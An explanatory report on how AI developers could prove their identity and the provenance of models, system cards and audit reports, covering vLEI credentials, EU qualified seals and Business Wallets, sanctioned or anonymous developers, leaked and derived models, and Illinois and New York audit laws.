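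Many American AI developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's online register doesn't normally list a company's directors. The issuer would therefore often have to rely on documents the company wrote itself, such as board minutes. A notary can certify that a copy of the minutes matches the original without knowing whether the minutes are accurate.

The person who releases models is also unlikely to appear in any register. GLEIF has another type of credential for functional roles such as release officer, and Larkfield can issue it directly. The verifier then has only Larkfield's word that this person holds the role, but that seems good enough, since Larkfield decides who releases its models.

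### When people or keys change

If Larkfield's head of security leaves, the company asks for her role credential to be revoked and authorises one for her successor. The company's own credential stays the same.

Replacing a key is also easier than it is with pinning. Each company has a permanent identifier and a public record of the keys that control it. When Larkfield creates its identifier, it records its current public keys and hashes of the public keys it will use next. To change keys, it reveals the next ones, and anyone can check them against the hashes. A thief who had copied all the current private keys could sign as Larkfield, but couldn't take over the identifier without the next private keys. If Larkfield lost both sets, the issuer could repeat its checks and give the company a credential for a new identifier.

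To have the company's credential revoked, Larkfield's representatives sign a request, which the issuer must act on within a time limit set in its agreement with GLEIF. GLEIF then updates the list of credentials on the company's public LEI page. Finextra's *How the vLEI enables digital verifiability in financial and ESG reporting* describes how, if a company ceases to exist, all the credentials it has given its staff become invalid together.

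That helps to spot a defunct company but causes problems with old files. If Larkfield's chief executive signed a system card in 2026 and left in 2028, the card is still genuine, but the credential behind its signature no longer verifies. A regulator that records the card's hash on arrival should therefore also record whether the credential verified at that time.

GLEIF can also revoke an issuer's credential, for example if the issuer fails its annual review or goes out of business. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) gives that issuer's customers up to 90 days to move to another issuer. The original issuer can't create new credentials during this time, but the existing ones stay valid.

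A 90-day grace period is reasonable after a bankruptcy, but after a break-in like DigiNotar's it would leave any false credentials valid for three months unless somebody revoked them one by one. Although a break-in is not among the listed reasons for the grace period, a verifier should ask GLEIF how it would handle one.

An intruder would also have to avoid being noticed. Issuers report each company credential to GLEIF, which lists it on the company's page, and GLEIF monitors the issuers' logs for unreported credentials. Larkfield could therefore spot a false credential in its name by watching its page. As with web certificates, a verifier is safer if it accepts only the issuer that Larkfield uses.

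### GLEIF's annual report, and use since then

GLEIF first used the vLEI in June 2022, to sign its own annual report for 2021. According to A-Team Insight, its chief financial officer and its auditors signed the financial statements, and its chief executive and board chair signed the whole report. A reader could check who had taken responsibility for each part, and the same approach would suit a system card with contributions from several teams.

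This was an easy test of the chain. GLEIF was still setting up its programme for approving issuers, so it probably issued the credentials itself. An organisation at the top of a chain can easily prove its identity to people who already trust it.

The older LEI is much more widely used than the vLEI. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) says that more than 100 jurisdictions include the LEI in their reporting rules, so many large AI developers probably have one already. GLEIF was still arguing for the vLEI's use in cross-border regulatory reporting in May 2026, which suggests that companies don't routinely sign filings with it. There seems to be no published count of the companies that hold a vLEI.

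Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, also wants companies to give vLEIs to their AI agents, so that a customer can check whom a chatbot represents. One example, Agent-Anchor, did well in a GLEIF competition in December 2025, but Kech describes it as a prototype. IBM and NVIDIA sign their models without a vLEI, and if a regulator required one now, most developers would have to start from scratch.

### Seals in European law

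An *electronic seal* is a digital signature that belongs to a company instead of a person. The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, lets companies put seals on documents and, according to its preamble, on other digital assets such as software code. Larkfield could therefore seal a model's manifest.

A seal is *qualified* if it meets three conditions:

- The seal must identify the company, stay under the company's control and reveal any later change to the file.
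- The company must keep the signing key in a certified device.
- A *qualified trust service provider*, in effect a certificate authority under government supervision, must have checked the company and issued the certificate.

The certificate gives the company's name and, where there is one, its registration number.

Courts throughout the EU must presume that a file with a qualified seal is unaltered and came from the company named in the certificate. Suppose Larkfield sends a regulator a system card with an alarming test result and later claims to have sent a different version. With an ordinary signature, the regulator might have to prove that the key was Larkfield's and that nobody else had used it. If the card had a qualified seal, Larkfield would have to produce evidence that the card wasn't its own. The presumption doesn't cover whether the test result is correct.

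This appeals more to regulators than to developers. If a thief got into Larkfield's systems and sealed a tampered model, a court would start by presuming that the model was Larkfield's. The certified device reduces this risk but, as the DigiNotar break-in showed, doesn't remove it.

A seal doesn't name the person who applied it, so Larkfield can keep using the same one when its staff change. But a verifier can't tell whether the chief executive approved the release or a junior engineer pressed a button. A qualified electronic *signature* does name a person and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but the verifier may need separate evidence that this person is authorized to act for Larkfield.

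### The trusted lists

Each EU country publishes a *trusted list* of the qualified providers it supervises, and the European Commission publishes a list of where to find them all. To check a seal on Larkfield's system card, a verifier's software does the following:

1. It checks the signature against the card and the public key in the certificate.
2. It identifies the provider that issued the certificate and finds it on the relevant national list.
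3. It confirms that the provider was qualified for seals when it issued the certificate and when Larkfield sealed the card.
4. It checks that nobody had revoked the certificate by then, and that the key was in a certified device.

A trusted list does the same job as a browser's root list, but a government compiles it and it has legal force. A provider may not offer a service as qualified until the list shows it as qualified. Every other EU country must then accept the provider's qualified seals, so a lax supervisor in one country could weaken qualified seals across the EU. A regulator can again limit the risk by accepting only Larkfield's usual provider.

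### The European Business Wallet

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a regulation on European Business Wallets, which would combine these tools in a single product. Companies would use the wallets to identify themselves, sign and seal documents, and exchange them with public authorities. Using a wallet would have the same legal effect as doing so on paper or in person, according to the European Parliament's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*.

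Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026), a compromise text for national ministers, each wallet would contain a unique identifier for its owner. EU companies would use the identifier they already have through their national registers, which the proposal treats as the authentic source for a company's details. A wallet could also hold an LEI.

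A company could also use its wallet to assign roles to employees. Under the compromise text, these roles are technical permissions that neither create nor limit anyone's legal power to represent the company. If Larkfield's wallet allows an employee to seal models, a verifier learns only that Larkfield set up the wallet that way. A regulator that wants proof of legal authority would still need a power of attorney or a register entry.

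Ministers adopted their position on June 9, 2026. The European Parliament had given its first approval by September 10, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026). On October 29, BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated tracker of EU legislation, listed the proposal as under negotiation between ministers and Parliament. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reported that EU leaders have asked for a deal before the end of the year, but nobody seems to have announced one by early December.

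A deal would not bring wallets into general use immediately. Under BILL, public bodies could keep using certain other secure channels for 36 months after the law takes effect. A European regulator that wants sealed system cards in 2027 can ask for qualified seals, which companies can already buy.

### Which Larkfield signs?

Larkfield has so far been a single company, but a large AI developer is usually a group. Suppose it consists of three:

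| Company | What it does | What its signature on a model would show |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Holdings, Inc. (Delaware) | Owns the other two | The parent company approved the release |
| Larkfield Research, Inc. (Delaware) | Trains and releases the models | The files came from the company that made them |
| Larkfield Europe Ltd (Ireland) | Sells access to European customers | The European seller passed these files on |

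Larkfield Research should sign the model, because it can compare the manifest with the files on its own training cluster. The Irish company could get a qualified seal most easily, but the law would then presume that the files came from it, when it may only have copied them. Larkfield Research could apply for a seal itself if it found a European provider willing to check a Delaware corporation.

The law may hold a different company responsible. The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its *provider*, the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. If the provider is Larkfield Holdings, the regulator should also ask for its signature on the same manifest.

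Reorganising a company can invalidate its earlier credentials. Suppose Larkfield Research merges into Larkfield Holdings in 2028. The old company's LEI becomes inactive, so vLEI credentials that contain it stop verifying, even though nothing is wrong with the models the company signed. Larkfield Holdings could sign the old manifests again if it had kept reliable copies.

### From the legal name to the brand

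Most users know the brand "Larkfield" and the website larkfield.example. They have never heard of Larkfield Research, Inc., and can't tell whether it is the company behind them. An LEI record can include a trading name, but this doesn't give the company exclusive use of the brand. A valid credential for Larkfield Research also doesn't show that the company owns the website.

Larkfield could close this gap with a link in each direction. It would publish its LEI on larkfield.example, and Larkfield Research would use its vLEI to sign a statement listing the group's websites and its accounts on Hugging Face and elsewhere. A hospital that had downloaded a model would then make four checks:

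1. It opens the website it already knows and reads the LEI there.
2. It looks up the LEI and finds Larkfield Research, Inc., with an active status.
3. It checks that the signed statement lists larkfield.example.
4. It checks that the model's signature leads to the same LEI.

Both links are needed. An impostor could print Larkfield's real LEI on a fake website, but couldn't get Larkfield Research to sign a statement listing that site. If the impostor had its own company, it could sign a statement claiming larkfield.example, but it couldn't put its own LEI on that site without breaking in. The hospital still has to know the right website beforehand, as it would with a web certificate.

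A regulator could save everybody this work by publishing a table of brands, websites and LEIs for the few dozen developers it deals with. Other verifiers could use the table even if they didn't trust the regulator with anything else, because each developer could check its own row and complain about a mistake.

### Shell companies with genuine papers

The easiest way to impersonate Larkfield might be to set up a real company. An impersonator could register Larkfield Research Ltd in a country with few checks, become its only director and apply for an LEI. GLEIF's rules for one-person companies would let the same person arrange the contract, represent the company and hold the official role. The issuer could follow every rule and find every document genuine.

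The impostor could then sign a tampered model as a director of Larkfield Research Ltd. Ian Carroll did something similar when he registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. GLEIF warns that a valid credential doesn't mean the company is honest or safe to do business with.

As with Carroll's certificate, the trick would fool people more easily than software. The fake company would have a different LEI, which software could check, but people are unlikely to memorise a 20-character code.

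Genuine documents also don't protect against fraud if the wrong person holds them. Fox Tempest probably used stolen identities with Microsoft. A vLEI issuer's live video call should make this harder, but an accomplice who looks like the photo might still get through. The vLEI and the seal both rely on company registers, so they carry over any false filing that a register has accepted.

### Outside the EU

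Anyone in the world can check a qualified seal, since the trusted lists are public. But a court in California has no duty to apply the EU's presumption and would probably treat the seal as ordinary evidence. GLEIF's chain for the vLEI works the same way in every country, but a valid credential carries no general legal presumption.

A developer that operates in several countries might therefore want both a vLEI and a qualified seal. It could use the vLEI to show which company signed and in what role, and the seal for documents that a European regulator might have to rely on in court. If Larkfield used both, it would pay for two sets of checks, and anyone verifying its signatures would need software for both.

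The Business Wallet may not connect the systems. The original proposal would let companies outside the EU have wallets and would let the EU recognize similar foreign systems. The ministers' compromise text would require wallet providers to have their main operations in the EU and be free of foreign control, and it mentions cooperation with systems that "like-minded partners" have set up or endorsed. An American or Chinese developer might get a wallet from a European provider, but whether the EU would accept a credential from the developer's own country could depend on the EU's relations with that country's government.

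## Developers whose identity or standing is disputed

Governments, browser makers and certificate authorities have argued for years over who may vouch for websites, and they could easily have the same disputes over AI developers. Most of these disputes are about whether an authority should serve a website's owner or whether browsers should accept the authority, not about who owns the website.

### Sanctions against Russian websites

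ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names. On February 28, 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked it by letter to remove .ru and Russia's other domains from the internet's directory and to help revoke their certificates, according to Campbell and Gahnberg's *Internet Impact Brief* (2022). ICANN refused, and it couldn't have revoked the certificates anyway because it doesn't issue them.

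Certificate authorities could have acted against Russian websites even where no law required it, and some people wanted them to. In *Stop issuing certificates to Russian websites*, a thread on the forum of the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, one poster pointed out that Amazon, Netflix and Heineken had given up Russian business at great cost to themselves. The poster wanted Let's Encrypt only to stop issuing new certificates, which would give Russian sites time to adjust. The main argument against this is that certificates protect visitors. If a Russian bank loses its certificate, its customers become easier to rob, whatever they think of the war.

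Some Russian sites lost access to certificates because certificate authorities in countries that had imposed sanctions could no longer renew them, according to Computing's *Russia to issue its own security certificates to beat sanctions*. Böck reported in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* (2022) that the Russian government set up its own authority in March 2022. Anyone can create a root authority in minutes, but getting browsers to accept it is much harder.

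More Russian sites lost their certificates in June 2026, when GlobalSign, a large Japanese-owned authority, revoked them for thousands of domains. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) attributes this to new CA/Browser Forum rules that require authorities to follow sanctions. IPinfo counted about 165,000 .ru domains with valid certificates that month, so the revocations probably affected only a small share of Russian sites. But according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers*, seven major banks now use certificates from the state's root, which no mainstream browser trusts, so their customers have to install the root by hand. Installing it also gives the Russian state the means to impersonate other sites, such as Google, to those customers.

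Neither report suggests that GlobalSign doubted the banks' identity. The standard format for revocation lists has codes for a stolen key and for a business that has closed, but none for sanctions, and browsers reject the certificate whatever the code. If an authority revoked an AI developer's certificate, a verifier might therefore not know whether someone had stolen the key or a government had sanctioned the company.

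### Kazakhstan's root

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install a root certificate from the government. Equipment at the provider could then pose as any website and decrypt and read the traffic before passing it on. Public logs would not have exposed the false certificates, because browsers don't require logging for roots that users install themselves, as many companies do for internal sites. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) reports that users and researchers found the interception affected about three dozen social media and communications sites.

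Kazakhstan's government said the certificate would protect people against fraud and hacking, according to ITPro's *Mozilla, Google move to block Kazakhstan's attempts to spy on its citizens*. A state that reads all traffic could block some fraudulent sites, but users cannot check that it does nothing else. Google and Mozilla blocked the root certificate even for people who had installed it (VentureBeat, *Google and Mozilla block Kazakhstan root CA certificate from Chrome and Firefox*). When providers tried again with a new root in December 2020, Mozilla blocked that one too (Mozilla, 2020).

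The browser makers were probably right, since many users had installed the root certificate only because their provider told them to. But two American organisations had overruled a government within its own borders and overridden users' own settings.

### Article 45

The European Union objected to the same power for different reasons. Besides qualified seals, its eIDAS regulation had created qualified certificates for websites. The same providers issue these certificates, which name the company behind a site. Few sites used them. Article 45 of a draft revision required browsers to accept them.

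There is a reasonable case for this. A few mostly American companies decide which certificate authorities the world's browsers accept, and European voters have no say. Those companies also made certificates with business names much less useful when they removed the names from the address bar.

Critics were more worried that browsers would no longer be able to reject authorities or set their own requirements for certificates. EU countries, and recognised countries outside the EU, could each choose authorities that every browser had to trust, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the Web* (2023). The Record reported that a near-final draft exempted the certificates from "any mandatory requirements" beyond those in the law. Read literally, this would have stopped browsers from requiring public logging, the safeguard that had exposed Symantec. More than 300 security experts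 signed a letter against the draft, and Google argued in *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) that it could hold back web security for decades.

The law the EU adopted in 2024 is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the certificates and display the company's identity, but the preamble leaves browser makers free to secure connections as they think best. Browser makers may also block particular certificates over substantiated security concerns, but must then notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates. If the supervisor finds that the certificates should remain qualified, it asks the browser maker to end the block.

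### A sanctioned developer

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is in a similar position to the Russian banks. In January 2025, the US government put the company, then better known as Zhipu, on its Entity List along with nine related companies. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and the government will normally refuse one. The government said the companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu replied that the decision had no basis in fact, according to Geopolitechs.

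Both sides agree on who Zhipu is. The Entity List gives its full legal name, two other names and its Beijing address, including the floor, which is more detail than most certificates contain. It is unclear whether issuing Zhipu a certificate would count as an export, but an American certificate authority might refuse as a precaution.

American developers can also lose their government's favour. Anthropic has had a dispute with the Pentagon, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only US citizens to access two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A foreign regulator with a system card for one of those models would still have needed to know whether the card came from Anthropic.

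Removing Zhipu's key from a root list would be a poor sanction. People could still download its models but would have more trouble telling genuine files from tampered ones. An agency that had banned Zhipu's models would also lose a way to recognise them. The list could instead keep the key and record the company's legal status in a separate field. Software could then confirm that a model came from Zhipu and refuse to load it for that reason.

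Some people would take an entry on the list as approval, as they do with badges. The list's keeper might also have a legal duty not to serve a sanctioned company. A keeper that publishes public keys for free seems to be in a better legal position than an authority that sells certificates, but it would still need legal advice.

### One list or several

Browser makers control the web's root lists because they make the software that checks certificates. The nearest equivalents for AI models are the sites and cloud services that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, and many of these are American. China's government would have little reason to accept their list, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept a Chinese one. An international body might do better, but it would have to obey the sanctions of the country where it was based. The developers could run the list themselves, but rivals have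 a motive to exclude one another.

Suppose the United States, China and the EU each keep a list. Every year, each has a 1% chance of accepting an impostor's key for Larkfield and a 20% chance of refusing the real Larkfield for political reasons, independently of the others.

| What a verifier requires | Chance of accepting the impostor | Chance that Larkfield is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| An entry on one particular list | 1% | 20% |
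| An entry on any of the three | 3% | 0.8% |
| The same key on at least two | 0.03% | 10% |

Requiring two lists is better than relying on one in both respects, but allies often impose sanctions together. If the United States and the EU always refused the same companies, Larkfield's chance of being shut out under the two-list rule would rise from 10% to 20%.

Governments could also agree to recognise one another's lists. With full recognition, a verifier in one country would accept a key from any list, including keys listed by mistake. Each government could instead vouch only for companies in its own register. Verifiers would then reject a false key for OpenAI on China's list, and the US government could not remove Zhipu from that list. Chrome set a similar limit in 2013, when it restricted the French government's certificate authority to French domains after false certificates for Google's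 sites had been issued under it.

This arrangement would make each developer dependent on its home government, which is awkward for a company in Anthropic's position. To reduce the risk, a verifier could keep a developer's already pinned keys if a government removes that developer without giving a security reason.

The committee behind the Entity List adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on it. On a list of trusted keys, removal is the penalty, so removing a key should be harder than adding one. If each of five board members independently has a 30% chance of supporting a politically motivated removal, the chance of a majority is about 16%, but the chance of at least four votes is only about 3%.

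Someone could misuse a stolen key while the board gathers four votes, so the board could let any member suspend a key for a few days on stated security grounds while the others investigate. The final version of the EU's law gives browsers a similar power.

### A leaked model: miqu, 2024

All these lists rely on developers wanting people to know which models are theirs. In January 2024, a model called miqu appeared on the forum 4chan and did so well in tests that people wondered whether Mistral had made it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

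Developers sign the models they mean to release, so a leaked model usually has no signature from its maker. Anyone who took the missing signature as evidence that the leaked model miqu wasn't Mistral's would have been wrong. The leaker could have added a valid signature, but it would have shown only that the leaker had a copy. Even Mistral's signature would have proved only that Mistral had the file and put its name to it. A company might sign a good model that someone else made, though companies seldom claim other people's bad ones.

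Larkfield could prepare for such a dispute by getting a trusted timestamp on its manifest as soon as training ends. The timestamp authority would see only a hash, so this wouldn't disclose the weights. If somebody else later claimed the model, Larkfield could show that it had the files earlier. But a compressed copy, such as miqu, has a different hash from the original weights, so Larkfield would have to timestamp every version it gave to customers.

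According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the leaked copy also contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that the developer can recognise later. If Larkfield put a different watermark in each customer's copy, it could tell which customer had leaked the model without the leaker's help. Outsiders couldn't repeat the check unless Larkfield told them where to look, and revealing that would make the watermark easier to remove.

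Mensch's statement included no hash, so a user couldn't tell whether a particular download was the leaked file or an altered copy. A signed statement with the hash would have fixed this, and could have made clear that Mistral had made the file but not released it. But it would also have helped people use a model they weren't supposed to have, so a developer in this position may prefer to leave them in doubt.

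### An anonymous model: Ox Alpha, 2026

Developers sometimes hide their names. On August 20, 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the provider had chosen to remain anonymous and would retain users' prompts. OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have also tested models anonymously, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The article suggests that foreign programmers who would ignore a launch by a little-known Chinese company may try a mysterious free model.

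Users looked for clues to who developed Ox Alpha in its tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into pieces. The leading theory was that Z.ai had built it, but another analysis pointed to Microsoft, according to Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026). *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reported that the tokenizer was one of OpenAI's, which made a Chinese developer seem less likely. One researcher ruled out the leading Chinese companies, according to tbreak.

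On August 26, Z.ai released the weights of Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026). Anyone can use OpenAI's public tokenizer, so it was never strong evidence that OpenAI had made the model. People had made a similar mistake in March, when they took an anonymous model from the phone maker Xiaomi for DeepSeek's next release, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

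For six days, American companies may have been unknowingly sending source code to a group under US export restrictions. OpenRouter doesn't specify which of the group's companies ran the model, so that company may not have been on the Entity List. A business with strict rules about suppliers should have avoided Ox Alpha, because it had no way to verify who was running it.

A developer can stay anonymous during a test and still prove afterwards that the model was its own:

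1. Before the test, Larkfield writes a statement with its name, the test name and the hash of the model's manifest. It adds a long random string.
2. It hashes the whole statement and asks the marketplace to put that hash on the model's page.
3. After the test, it publishes the statement and signs it with its company key.
4. Anyone can hash the statement and compare the result with the one on the page.

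Without the random string, people who already had the manifest's hash could try each likely developer's name until the result matched. A rival couldn't claim the model later, because it couldn't produce a statement in its own name with the same hash. But users would still have to rely on Larkfield's or the marketplace's assurance that the hosted model was the one in the manifest.

An anonymous release also makes counterfeiting easier. Before Z.ai published the weights, the Hugging Face user procrastiness set up a page, *Ox Alpha*, for compressed copies and warned people not to download files under that name unless they could verify their source. Someone less honest could have uploaded malware, and users would have had no public key from the real developer to check it against.

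### A derived model: Composer 2, 2026

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a model series from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the final one. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

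If Cursor had signed Composer 2, the signature would have been valid but would not have shown that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's signature on Kimi K2.5 would not have covered Composer 2 either, because further training changes the weights.

Cursor could have signed a statement that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 and included the hash of Kimi's manifest in it. Moonshot could have signed another permitting this use. A verifier would then know that both companies agreed on the model's origin. But if Cursor had left Kimi out of its statement, the signature would still have been valid. To catch the omission, somebody would have needed other evidence, such as the traces users found, or access to both sets of weights.

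These histories can become long. Miqu went from Meta to Mistral, then to a customer, then to the public. Each party could have truthfully signed a statement about its own step, but the leaker had good reason not to sign one.

### Sales, mergers and bankruptcy

A developer's name can also become disputed after the company changes hands. Suppose Larkfield goes bankrupt and another company buys its models at auction.

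Whoever runs the sale has to raise money for the creditors, and Larkfield's signing key might be worth more to an impostor than to an honest buyer. Even an honest buyer shouldn't get the key, because they could use it to sign a new system card for a model from before the sale, and readers would think the people who had tested the model wrote it.

Larkfield should instead use the old key to sign a handover statement that names the buyer's key, the models it covers and a date. It should publish the statement in a log and then destroy the old key. Verifiers would accept the old key only for signatures with a trusted timestamp from before the handover. For later signatures, they would accept the buyer's key. If two buyers took different models and both called themselves Larkfield, the statement would show which buyer was responsible for each model.

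| What happens to Larkfield | What it should do with its key |
|---|---|
| Somebody buys its shares | Keep the key and announce the new owner |
| Somebody buys only its models | Sign a handover to the buyer's key |
| It merges into another company | Sign a handover before the merger |
| It closes without a buyer | Sign a final list of its releases and destroy the key |

Verifiers are most likely to miss a sale of shares, because the company, its domain and its key all stay the same. For example, the payments company Stripe was buying OpenRouter when Ox Alpha appeared, according to tbreak. A signature from OpenRouter would look the same before and after the purchase. A regulator that cares who controls a developer has to require it to report changes of ownership.

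A company that collapses suddenly might not sign anything. If its domain lapses, a stranger can register it and get a valid certificate for it. If a former employee still has a copy of the key, nobody may be left to revoke it. To guard against this, Larkfield could sign a revocation in advance and leave it with a regulator to publish if the company disappears. The regulator could misuse the revocation to make verifiers reject Larkfield's genuine models, but it couldn't sign anything in Larkfield's name.

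## Signing system cards and audit reports

A signature on a system card is of limited use unless it also shows which model the card describes. Suppose a regulator receives a PDF of Larkfield's latest system card by email. To use it as evidence, the regulator needs answers to six questions, which Larkfield could provide in one short signed statement sent with the PDF.

| What the regulator needs to know | What Larkfield's signed statement should contain |
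|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the document? | The PDF's hash |
| Which company issued it? | The company's legal name and register number |
| Could the signer speak for the company? | The signer's role, backed by a company credential |
| Which model did the company test? | The hash of the model's manifest |
| When did it run the tests? | The test dates, with a trusted timestamp on the statement |
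| Has it corrected the document since? | A version number, the previous version's hash and a place to look for newer ones |

A model's name doesn't identify which version an evaluator tested. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it. Anthropic then released a later version. Both versions were called "Claude Opus 4", but their manifests would have had different hashes.

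Corrections are harder to handle. Suppose the card reports that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and Larkfield later discovers a scoring error and changes the figure to 89%. Larkfield signs a second version that includes the hash of the first, so anyone who has the second version can tell which document it replaced. But someone who has only the first version sees a valid signature and no sign of the correction, so they have to check Larkfield's website or a public log for a newer version.

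### What the laws require

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits.

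Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), yearly audits begin in 2028. The auditor's report must describe the methods, list the people involved and include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results". The Act doesn't specify a digital signature, so a scanned one would apparently do, even though anyone can paste one into a PDF.

The audit covers the developer's conduct, not a particular model. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and issued the required reports. Since the developer may revise its framework during the year, the audit report should include the hash of each version the auditor checked.

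An auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act creates no licence or register for auditors, so the state has no official record of an unfamiliar firm's public key when its report arrives.

A separate rule covers system cards. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its website, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must include the release date and supported languages, among other things, but need not include a hash or other exact identifier. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and they could easily add a hash there.

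New York also requires developers to publish their transparency reports on their own websites, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A reader who opens the report there has the site's web certificate as evidence of where it came from. Someone who receives the PDF by email doesn't have that evidence.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. A regulator that has asked Larkfield for a document through a known contact already has a fair idea of who sent it.

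The most useful provision for checking signatures may be the requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security from January 1, 2027. The statement lists every name the developer does business under, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every year and whenever a frontier model changes owners.

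The agency decides what the form asks for, so it could probably ask for a public key without a new law. It could then phone one of the three contacts to confirm the key, and publish the key beside the developer's name on the list it already has to keep. New York requires a similar statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

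Auditors don't file these statements, so the agency would have to get their keys from the auditors themselves. If it asked developers for the keys instead, a developer that wanted to forge an audit could supply a key of its own.

### Signing a report that somebody will redact

In Illinois, the audited company sends the auditor's report to the state. Larkfield receives the report, removes trade secrets and other sensitive material, and has 30 days to publish the redacted version and send it to the agency and the attorney general.

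An ordinary digital signature doesn't survive this, because blacking out a single word breaks it just as rewriting a finding would.

The auditor can avoid the problem by signing the report in pieces, much as a developer signs a manifest of separate files. Suppose the auditor is an invented firm called Tarnbrook Audit:

1. Tarnbrook divides the report into 40 numbered passages, adds a long random string to each and hashes them.
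2. It signs the list of 40 hashes.
3. Larkfield removes passages 12 and 31, along with their random strings. It publishes the other 38 passages with theirs, and the signed list.
4. A reader hashes the 38 passages and compares the results with the list.

If everything matches, the reader knows that Larkfield removed two passages and changed nothing else. The random strings keep readers from recovering the removed text by checking guesses against its hash.

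Tarnbrook should choose passages long enough that removing one can't reverse the meaning of another. Larkfield has to keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so an investigator who obtained it later could check the missing passages against the same list.

Tarnbrook should also publish the hash of the list in a transparency log on the day it delivers the report. Otherwise, only the two companies may know when the 30 days began, or that the report exists. If Larkfield disliked the findings, it might withhold the report and hire another auditor. The Act would still require it to publish the first report, but the agency might never learn that the report existed.

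### A model the regulator never holds

Anyone who downloads an open model can check its files against the manifest. But many leading models are closed, which means the developer runs them on its own servers and customers only send prompts and get answers back. If Larkfield puts a closed model's manifest hash in its system card, outsiders have no files to compare it with.

The hash is worth more if an independent auditor signs it too:

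1. Larkfield copies the model onto a computer in its own data centre that Tarnbrook controls during the audit.
2. Tarnbrook hashes the files with its own software.
3. Tarnbrook tests that copy.
4. Both companies sign a statement that contains the manifest's hash, the test dates and the hash of Tarnbrook's report. They enter it in a public log.

Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or removing materials, and lets them restrict the notes auditors take. But a 64-character hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about them, so Larkfield would have little reason to keep it secret.

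The statement makes it difficult for Larkfield to misrepresent later which model Tarnbrook tested. If the model causes an accident a year later and a court orders Larkfield to produce the tested version, any substitute will have the wrong hash. Larkfield could pass off a substitute only if Tarnbrook had helped it at the time of the audit.

But Larkfield could start serving a different model the next day under the same name, and the statement would still verify. The company might have an innocent reason, such as switching to a compressed copy to save money or fixing a fault with further training. The hidden instructions and filters around a model also affect its answers. Larkfield could include these in the manifest too, but it would need a new statement every time it adjusted a filter.

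Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that one of the main difficulties in checking another country's AI is making sure that evaluators test the right model. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims. A published hash would help whistleblowers, because an employee could compare it with the files on the company's servers and report a mismatch. The Illinois Act protects employees who are responsible for handling safety incidents, but an engineer who only maintains the servers might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

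### Running the tests in protected hardware

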